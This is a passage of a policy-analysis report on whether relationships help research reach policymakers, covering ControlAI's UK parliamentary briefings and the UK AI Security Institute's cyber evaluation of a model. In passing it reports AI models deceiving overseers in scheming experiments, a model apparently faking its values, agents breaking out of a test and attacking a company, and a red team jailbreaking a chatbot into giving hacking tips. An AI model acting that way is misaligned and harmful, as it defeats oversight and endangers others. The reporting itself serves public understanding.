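Relationships with researchers helped with 19 documents, and consultants helped with 20. Both were associated with higher engagement with research. Staff who mentioned relationships had found more research and more kinds of it, and those who mentioned consultants had also judged its relevance and quality more carefully. But neither was associated with more use of research in the document.

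As in Landry and colleagues' Canadian results, contact seems to help mostly with access and attention. Williamson and colleagues suggest that contact still improves policy, because officials who know researchers probably base their decisions on better evidence, even if they don't use more of it. That's plausible, but they had no independent check on the quality of the evidence used in the documents.

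The null result on use isn't conclusive either. Nineteen documents is a small group, and an interviewee with a close relationship to a researcher may not have thought to mention it. The test of whether the total number of helpful factors predicted use came fairly close to significance (p = 0.09). All the scores rely on officials' own accounts, and all six agencies had volunteered for a programme to improve their use of research. The result is better evidence that relationships aren't enough than that they make no difference.

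Williamson and colleagues also cite an English study in which a service that answered health commissioners' questions with evidence briefings did not significantly increase their intention to use research. Officials often seem to prefer a conversation even when such a service exists. A conversation is quicker, and officials can ask what a result means for their own problem.

### What researchers and officials say about trust and timing

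Much of the confidence that relationships help research get used comes from asking people what matters. *Research evidence and policy* (Naude, Zani and colleagues, 2015) cites two reviews of such work, by Lavis and colleagues and by Innvær and colleagues, which found that personal interaction and good timing make research more likely to be used. However, Innvær and colleagues were reviewing policymakers' perceptions, and the Sydney results show that people can sincerely name an obstacle that has little to do with what they end up doing. The same may be true of the things they say would help.

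Interviews are better at showing why a relationship might be useful. Naude and colleagues interviewed ten provincial health officials in South Africa and held focus groups with 46 regional officials in Cameroon. The officials described slow consultations with clinicians, managers and communities, in which research played a part but was seldom the main influence. One South African official said that the government wants answers "like by yesterday", while producing evidence takes time. An official who already knows a researcher can at least ask what existing studies suggest before the deadline.

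A Cameroonian official said that "one needs a researcher to lean on", and that there had been no formal links with universities for more than ten years. This official didn't know how to reach senior academics without an introduction. Another had searched the internet, found contradictory results and couldn't tell which were reliable. Trust helps here because people who can't assess a study themselves have to rely on their judgment of whoever recommends it.

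Corluka, Hyder and colleagues (2015), in *Survey of Argentine Health Researchers on the Use of Evidence in Policymaking*, had researchers rate contact and trust on the same scale, which few studies do. About 65 percent of the researchers who answered thought personal contact with decision-makers had very much influence on whether policy used research, compared with 48 percent for trust between politicians and researchers. Higher shares said the same of the government budget (71 percent) and the personal interests of political advisers (72 percent).

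These responses do not show that contact matters more than trust. More than 80 percent of the respondents had never contributed to a decision, and most worked in laboratory sciences, so they were largely guessing about a process they had not seen. The question also did not distinguish one meeting from twenty, and "personal contact" probably implied some trust to many of them.

### Evidence on empathy

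None of these studies measured empathy. The closest evidence is the advice the South African officials gave Naude and colleagues, that researchers should be closer to health services so that they understand the context before choosing their questions. This might improve the research as well as the relationship, since a study designed with the people who will carry out its recommendations is less likely to propose something they can't afford.

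Social psychologists have better measurements, though from a different setting. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's meta-analysis of more than 500 studies found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice. Their follow-up, *How Does Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?* (2008), compared three explanations: people learn more about the other group, become less anxious about dealing with it, or become better at taking its perspective and feeling empathy. All three played some part, but greater knowledge appeared to matter less than lower anxiety and greater empathy.

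Applying this to researchers and officials is an inference, but if the pattern holds, teaching researchers about parliamentary procedure would do less for the relationship than making meetings feel safe. A staffer might worry about exposing her ignorance or seeing her questions quoted in a newspaper. A researcher can ease these worries by offering a private conversation and starting with the basics without being asked.

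But Pettigrew and Tropp studied prejudice towards groups of people, which is a very different outcome from research use. An official can think warmly of AI researchers and still ignore their research. Interviews by Haynes and colleagues suggested that empathy may get a researcher a second meeting without changing the decision.

### Relationships in AI policy

The evidence on AI comes from people who work on bringing research to policymakers. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) examine sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. From two case studies, they conclude that meaningful relationships are key to getting such research into AI governance. They argue against the common advice that researchers should simply "translate" their findings for policymakers, because translation alone overlooks how complicated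 policymaking is.

This agrees with the Sydney finding that access to research doesn't guarantee its use, though it gives relationships more weight than the Sydney scores would justify. Two cases can show how a relationship contributed, but not how often similar relationships had no effect or whether a good two-page summary from a stranger would have worked as well.

*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* is a report from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to civilisation, including advanced AI. In it, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes describe six of the centre's own engagements. They interviewed six CSER experts, a science-policy broker and a policymaker, surveyed nine experts and ran a focus group with 26 people.

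The six cases needed quite different kinds of contact. The AI case began with an open call for evidence from the House of Lords, which people could answer without knowing anyone there. CSER's team wrote a concise paper and assigned each follow-up question to the colleague who knew most about it. At the United Nations talks on biological weapons, the researchers first held conversations to build trust and learn what the participants expected. They then held a workshop for the participants under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it.

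Setting up an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of parliamentarians who share an interest, depended more on the number of supporters, because ten MPs had to sign up. CSER kept a database of possible allies, adapted a standard message to each one's concerns, and approached them through events, constituency surgeries and cold e-mails. Personal ties helped here too.

Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers who want MPs' support to focus on a few MPs at first, rather than seek the attention of many. They leave open whether the centre as a whole should engage with fewer policy processes and understand each well, or engage with as many as possible to learn from experience and spread the chances of success. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs large numbers of UK parliamentarians it has no earlier ties with, has chosen something closer to the second strategy.

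The CSER cases can't show which is better. Staff were describing their own work, and the report presents all six engagements as successful, so there are no failures to compare them with. The interviewers asked the broker and the policymaker what had made them trust a particular academic, but the report doesn't give their answers separately.

Its checklist does include something like empathy, in that researchers should look up a new contact's interests and history and show political advisers that a recommendation won't lose them votes. Another item is whether the researchers' narratives trigger emotional appeals, which is closer to persuasion. A good lobbyist would do both, and an official may find it hard to tell whether someone understands her position or is merely using it. Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that CSER still needed to work out where providing information ends and advocacy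 begins.

### How close ties can mislead

Relationships also affect which research an official hears about. Williamson and colleagues point out that what officials learn from a conversation depends on whom they ask, and may not reflect the best available evidence. A researcher whom a minister trusts may overrate her own results or be out of date on a related subject, and the minister is less likely to ask anyone else the more he trusts her.

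In the child health network in Burkina Faso, the odds that one person gave evidence to another were about ten times as high if the tie completed a triangle of three connected people. Such clusters help people work through complicated ideas together because they hear them repeatedly, but they also tend to recirculate what everyone in the group already believes. Shearer and colleagues think the development partners' campaign may have produced the triangles, in which case the closeness came partly from advocacy.

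When introductions come through colleagues, outsiders are also at a disadvantage. A good researcher at a less famous university may never get one, and the Cameroonian official had the same problem from the government side. In AI policy, a small circle of advisers who share assumptions about the risks could exclude both people who think the danger is exaggerated and people who think it is understated.

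However, close ties don't always produce closed groups. Contrary to their expectations, Shearer and colleagues found no general tendency for people to exchange evidence mostly with others like themselves. For malaria, people were much less likely to request evidence from someone in their own organisation than from someone outside it. Shearer and colleagues attribute this to arrangements that encourage government officials to work with research organisations. An agency could similarly require staff to consult at least one expert who is new to them, though this would take time.

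### How to separate amount from quality

A study would have to vary the amount and quality of contact independently to separate their effects. It could randomly assign legislative offices to one meeting or six, and within each group to a standard briefing or a conversation that starts from the office's own questions. The researchers' credentials and the findings they present would have to be the same throughout, because otherwise an effect of better evidence would look like an effect of better contact. Keeping the meetings the same length would also help, since a tailored conversation can easily take twice as long as a briefing.

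Studies should measure trust separately, by asking both sides before the first meeting and after the last. To measure empathy, the researcher could write down what she thinks the office has to decide, by when, and what worries it most. Comparing her answers with the office's own would show whether she understood its position, which asking how well the meeting went would not show.

The study would have to measure each stage of uptake separately. Staff could answer a few factual questions to test understanding, and coders who don't know which offices got which treatment could look for the finding in speeches and bills. At least one of the findings should be unwelcome to the office. If offices listen to trusted researchers only when they support what the member already wanted, the relationship is leading to symbolic use of the research.

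Some of the influence would still be hard to see. Knight Foundation's *Bridging the divide*, based on interviews with roughly 40 people in government, the media, industry and civil society, describes research on digital media spreading indirectly through news coverage and closed-door briefings. Offices could record some of this by keeping a simple log of who else they spoke to, including company representatives.

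The main practical obstacle to a trial is the number of offices it would need. Suppose that 30 percent of offices would normally act on a finding and better contact would raise this to 40 percent. A trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference needs about 350 offices in each group, or 700 in total, and the US Congress has only 535 voting members. State legislatures or local councils could provide enough offices, if the finding concerns something they have the power to decide.

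## ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they started the campaign in late 2024, and they write to members whether or not they have shown interest in AI. The campaign is therefore a useful test of what large-scale outreach can achieve without existing relationships.

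But it tests advocacy as well as the use of research. ControlAI's staff are issue advocates in Pielke's sense. They ask parliamentarians for a signature, whereas the researchers in the congressional trial weren't allowed to press anyone to support a bill.

### From a cold e-mail to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads the UK briefings. At first she looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) that cold e-mails worked better than she expected. If a parliamentarian doesn't answer the first or second e-mail, she keeps writing, because she thinks a reply depends mostly on her e-mail being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says nobody has been angry about this and some people have thanked her.

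Parliamentarians who accept get a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two ControlAI staff. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their offices rarely have anyone with time to read up on the subject, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems, and some peers (members of the House of Lords) have none.

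ControlAI then asks the parliamentarian to sign a four-sentence statement. Signatories state that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They contrast useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which they say "would compromise national and global security", and call on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

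Signatories affirm that experts have warned of extinction, which is true, but they needn't agree with the warning. The promise of binding regulation comes from Labour's election manifesto, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. Still, the first staffers and MPs to see the statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but parliamentarians did sign it.

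The campaign began without personal ties to parliamentarians. After each meeting, García Martínez tries to ask which colleagues might be interested, and requests an introduction if she can't reach them herself. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. The number of supporters then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that because supporters were introducing colleagues and more constituents were writing to their MPs.

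The last steps are a public statement in the parliamentarian's own words and then action in Parliament, such as a question, debate or amendment. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since tried to bring up the options earlier in the conversation.

### Why the briefings lean on named authorities

García Martínez is a policy adviser with no scientific standing. If she says on her own authority that AI could cause human extinction, the natural reply is "How so?", and she has to make the case herself. So she shows the parliamentarian the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the best-known AI scientists, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians reply that company bosses exaggerate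 the dangers to attract investment. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

García Martínez cites the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, on the risk of losing control of AI systems, along with a speech in which the UK's technology secretary quoted it. Her experimental evidence comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo's paper *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes models that sometimes deceived the people overseeing them in order to pursue a goal. She recommends Apollo's two-minute video of the results and often tells parliamentarians that *The Times* covered the work.

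The extinction statement seems to do most to get a parliamentarian's attention. It is one sentence of opinion about priorities, not a research finding, and it comes from people whose judgement a legislator can't easily dismiss. Relying on it makes sense when the listener can't check the underlying studies, but a parliamentarian's signature is then weak evidence that they have understood any of those studies. The claim that opening with named authorities works better than opening with the advocate's own arguments is García Martínez's impression from many meetings, and ControlAI hasn't reported a controlled comparison of the two.

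She does try to get parliamentarians to do more than defer to authority. If a journalist asks them about the campaign, they can't reply that it was "a compelling pitch from nice people", so the briefings use short points that they can repeat later. One is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and don't fully understand the result.

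### What the sign-up figures count

García Martínez reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers her ControlAI team had met and asked to sign had done so. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, put the figure at about one in two up to January 2026. The most detailed evaluation, by the forum user lgonza and a co-author, gives 48.5 percent up to May 2026.

| Date | Contact | Signatories | Reported rate |
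|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | Not stated | 1 in 3 of the lawmakers met and asked |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 | None |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5%, leaving out existing supporters and people who signed without a meeting |

The rates count different things, so they don't show that the briefings became more persuasive. The 48.5 percent leaves out two groups that the earlier figure may have included. Someone briefed in April 2025 had only a few weeks to sign before García Martínez published her count, but had had a year by May 2026. More of the later meetings also came through colleagues, so the attendees were probably more sympathetic to begin with.

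Dividing the 125 signatories by 160 meetings gives 78 percent, which overstates how often a meeting led to a signature. If 48.5 percent of roughly 160 meetings produced a signature, meetings account for only about 80 signatories. The other 45 or so, more than a third of the total, must have signed without being briefed first, either by e-mail or before their meeting began. lgonza and the co-author estimate that constituents' e-mails led directly to between five and ten signatures. The rest may have signed because a colleague had, or because ControlAI's own e-mail was enough.

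These rates leave out the parliamentarians who never replied. Miotti says ControlAI started with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and by May 2026 it had 93 signatories at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. So about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent, had signed. The other 32 signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The sources also disagree about when the campaign began. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic ones to November, while Miotti's results and the evaluation start in December. The start date affects any estimate of the campaign's speed. Gaining 125 signatories in 16 months is a rate of 94 a year, but the rate falls to 75 a year over the 20 months counted from September 2024.

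### How the staff try to earn trust

People constantly try to influence parliamentarians, so García Martínez thinks sounding confident counts for little with them and may even arouse suspicion. She prefers to show competence by knowing the details of her subject, saying how certain she is of a claim, and admitting when a question is outside her expertise.

A background in computer science or a child working in the technology industry made more difference to a meeting than party did, although she had expected the parties to need different approaches. She says, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," and the staff keep the same message for everyone because parliamentarians would soon notice an inconsistency. They do choose examples to suit the person.

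García Martínez also asks parliamentarians about their own concerns and lets them talk, since the aim is to find a way of working together. Members and staff told her they were glad to have a setting where they could ask "silly questions". This fits research on contact between groups, which suggests that lowering anxiety may matter more than conveying facts.

Giving people time is part of the same approach. An MP once offered to fetch coffee when a short meeting was already starting late. García Martínez declined because of the queue, but her colleague accepted. He told her afterwards that visitors who rush through their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave.

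This is the staff's view of their own work, and García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so she judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as signing, making introductions or sponsoring an event. By February 2026 she had held just over 150 meetings, only about ten of them follow-ups. E-mails and chance encounters may have kept some relationships going, but most parliamentarians seem to have had a single meeting. That was enough to persuade many of them to sign, though a politician risks much less by signing than by rebelling against her party.

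### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatories was impressive, so they compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They declare an obvious potential conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft.

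The evaluation concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest of the nine campaigns, gaining 94 parliamentarians a year, or about 31 for each of its three full-time parliamentary advisers. But the ControlAI total includes peers and devolved members, while some of the other totals cover only MPs. The evaluation's own figures for MPs alone give a different result.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs gained | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff |
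|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | About 46 in 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 in 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | EU referendum | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour, which lgonza and the co-author consider its closest equivalent. The efficiency claim is also shaky. Zero Hour gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, including peers, or about 22 per member of its parliamentary staff if it had two and 45 if it had one.

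A good counterargument is that ControlAI's subject was much less familiar. The evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign. Climate change and the EU were already established political issues when the other campaigns in the table began. The Big Ask also collected its signatures on an early day motion, a formal proposal that is very easy for MPs to sign.

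lgonza and the co-author exaggerate when they say ControlAI began with none of the advantages the others had. It had a manifesto promise to hold the government to and a statement signed by some of the most famous people in AI. Public opinion was also favourable. In a poll ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87 percent of the British public supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release.

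The comparison also has no control group. ControlAI didn't leave a random set of parliamentarians uncontacted, so it's unclear how many would have taken up the issue anyway with so much AI news. lgonza and the co-author accept this, but think ControlAI was clearly the major contributor, because they found legislators making such strong statements only in the UK. ControlAI does seem to have been the major contributor to the coalition, since somebody has to write a statement and circulate it. The argument is less convincing for the signatories' beliefs, because the UK had also hosted the first AI safety summit and set up a government institute to study the risks. There is some evidence that the method works elsewhere. One staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

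### From signatures to a bill

When the campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. A parliamentarian had earlier asked when the government would consult on rules for the most advanced systems. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reproduces the answer, which was a general statement about supporting regulators and included no date.

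The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one about an international moratorium. On 18 March a group of MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's signatories, drafted it with the organisation's input. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

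Ministers still had other plans for legislation. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker complained that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Six weeks later, a minister told peers that the government was preparing a regulation for growth bill and relied on its AI Security Institute to understand what models could do (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

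On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the organisation wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors, and require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or imprisonment.

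The clearest case of the campaign reaching the text stage is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. The government wouldn't back it, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was set for 13 November, and the bill was unlikely to get much further. The article also reported that the government had rejected a kill switch. The number of signatories is a poor guide to support for the bill, because they signed a call for binding regulation, not a ban.

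The government's tone changed considerably during the autumn. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would explore strengthening parts of the cyber security bill to protect services such as hospitals, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control.

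Sobel had called for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency, so the campaign may have had some influence. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes the prime minister's warning to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also names the institute and doesn't mention ControlAI.

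Burnham had other reasons to be worried. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and a cyberattack that Burnham said was "enabled using AI tools" had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026, but it mostly spoke to backbenchers and peers, while AI companies had far more meetings with ministers. ControlAI's supporters may have made it easier for Burnham to speak as he did, since a prime minister who raises the alarm needs people in Parliament who will take it seriously. The public record doesn't show whether that happened.

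### Whether the shortage is research or political will

García Martínez argues that AI policy needs many more advocates. She cites an estimate by the forum writer Mass_Driver that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, though she cares less about the exact ratio than he does. Mass_Driver found congressional offices that didn't know AI developers fall outside existing whistleblower laws, and another research paper wouldn't fix that. *Best practices already exist*, an Alignment Forum post, makes a similar case from an Anthropic experiment in which a model appeared to fake its values. Some people had expected such evidence to halt AI development, but within days experts were debating whether it counted.

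Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, is harsher. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he says that the world doesn't lack technical work such as evaluations, and that people choose it partly to avoid telling the public and politicians about extinction. He thinks the missing steps are getting politicians' attention, informing them and finding something each of them can do. He says little about persuasion because he believes people naturally care about staying alive once they know of the danger.

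One reader replied that the evidence for this was thin. He counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time and looked up five at random. He could find comments about superintelligence from only one, Ben Lake. The others had said nothing about AI or had talked about matters such as deepfakes and data centres. He added that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of chatbots, so a few dozen signatures critical of AI might be fairly easy to get. Alfour answered that his main point was only that experts had wrongly told ControlAI that politicians couldn't hear about extinction.

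Five MPs is a tiny sample, but the one success, Lake's speech, drew heavily on Apollo's experiments, so research that Alfour considers beside the point gave a politician something specific to say. Sobel's bill would need even more such research. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the UK's security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. A regulator could enforce that only with reliable tests for those abilities, preferably run before the system is finished.

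Another reader argued that attention and information might be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that they must really be persuaded before they pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour answers that campaigns should ask for a series of public actions, each harder than the last. Both views fit the record so far. Parliamentarians have moved from signatures to debates, an amendment and a bill, but none of these has yet forced the government to act.

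### Whether to talk about extinction first

Alfour also thinks policy organisations have a duty to mention extinction if that is what worries them. Many of the experts he consulted wanted ControlAI to stay within the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas, and some suggested it focus on current issues.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, gives the best evidence for opening with something other than extinction. It describes a randomised trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, human extinction scored 14. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise argues that protests about future superintelligence can rally only a limited number of people, and that anger at AI executives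 has wider appeal.

These results concern members of the public, who read a text and then decided whether to act on it. Parliamentarians in a briefing can ask questions, and their job includes dealing with dangers that voters rarely think about. The forum post describes ControlAI's work with parliamentarians as critical. It also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms. So there may be little conflict between briefing legislators on extinction risk and campaigning to the public on more immediate harms.

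ControlAI's approach is also less blunt than Alfour's essay suggests. Its statement to parliamentarians opens with the risk of extinction but soon turns to growth, national security and a manifesto promise. NC12 was an amendment to a bill on cyber security, which the government already considered a priority. Sobel told MPs that Britain had to "take back control" to be truly sovereign. Supporters also have their own aims. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

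Tying a warning to something the listener already cares about can be honest, provided the speaker doesn't hide her main concern. In a comment on Alfour's essay, a critic called ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge, saying that the campaign had set out its arguments openly. But an official who suspects a hidden motive may stop trusting the adviser on other subjects too. That risk is much lower if the adviser has told the official about both concerns from the start.

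## Researchers employed inside government: the UK AI Security Institute and US congressional fellows

A researcher employed by the government usually doesn't have to ask for every meeting, as ControlAI's advisers do, because the officials who need her findings are her colleagues. She may hear on Monday that ministers want to write to businesses by Wednesday, and she can tell whoever is drafting the letter what a test does and doesn't show. If she has security clearance, officials can also discuss threats with her that they would never describe to an outsider. But she gives up much of her freedom to speak in public, because her employer decides what to publish and when.

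The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most developed example of AI safety researchers employed inside government. The US Congress has no equivalent of its own and relies partly on fellows, technical specialists who work temporarily in a legislator's office. Industry or private funders often pay for them.

### From a taskforce to an institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 with about £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes how the UK's approach shaped similar institutes in the United States and Japan. All three were technical government bodies that tested advanced AI systems and had no regulatory powers. AISI can therefore report that a model is dangerous, but it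 can't order the developer to change it or keep it off the market.

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that this better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical and biological weapons. He said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement from the science department (DSIT), that the institute's work wouldn't change, though the same document ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The new name probably helped the institute find readers in government, since several departments already have to deal with hackers and weapons.

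The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at roughly 100 people, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, gives figures of more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. The US equivalent gets about $10 million a year. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that AISI has exemptions from the usual civil service pay limits, but many of its staff took a pay cut to join.

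AISI staff are also bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. The Mint column reports that they privately discuss their worries about new models, and that many would like the government to intervene more. To hear the public case for more intervention, people must turn to outside groups such as ControlAI.

### Who gets the results

AISI shares its results with developers, often before they release the model. For example, AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team tells the company about such problems, and the company tries to fix them and reports back. In a September 2026 letter quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI said it was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic.

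The government's description of how results reach officials is much more general. In a written answer from March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it says that AISI "shares its insights with government departments" to help them manage risks to critical infrastructure.

### What AISI found about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

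The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

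The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can carry out the whole attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the test's limit on computation, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could get from it.

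### From the test to a ministers' letter

The technology secretary and the security minister responded two days later with *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The letter mentions an OpenAI announcement from the previous night, so it was still being edited shortly before publication. An outside researcher would have struggled to get a finding into the letter on that schedule.

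The letter conveys only part of the finding's meaning. It doesn't mention that the simulated networks had no defenders, and it says "frontier model capabilities" are doubling every four months, down from every eight. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a narrower AISI measure, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. A business leader who read only the letter could easily think that all of AI's abilities were doubling every four months. The four-month figure doesn't appear in the published evaluation, so the ministers or their officials must have got it from other AISI work.

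The practical advice came through better. AISI had recommended basic security measures and pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme. Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to get certified and boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting. The scheme already existed, and according to the letter, the defences against AI-driven attacks are the same as for traditional ones, so the evaluation made existing advice more urgent but didn't change it. PoliticsHome reports that the cybersecurity sector received the government's response well.

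Less than a week later, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the risks from such models under their existing security duties. She described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, where the ministers had written "substantially". The two official readers took quite different impressions from the same short evaluation, though both descriptions have some basis in it. It found continued improvement on the isolated tasks and significant improvement on the long simulated attack.

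AISI's influence on the financial authorities is less certain. In mid-May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly warned firms that current models could already exceed a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities. AISI's work may well have informed their statement, but the text mentions neither AISI nor Mythos. A note at the end says the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations.

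### Where the public record ends

The evaluation reached the public position stage within two days, and Ofcom then used it to explain what existing duties required. There is much less evidence that it led to changes in the law. Kendall and Jarvis pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. According to Westminster Brief, when a parliamentarian asked whether the government would change the bill because of what the new models could do, the minister began by praising AISI's work on Mythos. The National Cyber Action Plan, due "shortly" according to the April letter, was still a week away at the start of December.

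None of these documents shows who briefed the ministers, whether AISI's researchers saw a draft of the letter, whether they objected to its wording, or how many businesses did what it asked. Ofcom promised to contact operators to check their progress, which might eventually provide some evidence of implementation.

It's also unclear how much difference AISI made. Anthropic had itself said the model was too dangerous to release, and ministers might have written to businesses for that reason alone. AISI's test meant they didn't have to rely on the company's claim, which probably mattered, given that some parliamentarians had told ControlAI that company bosses exaggerate the dangers.

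### A letter to the prime minister

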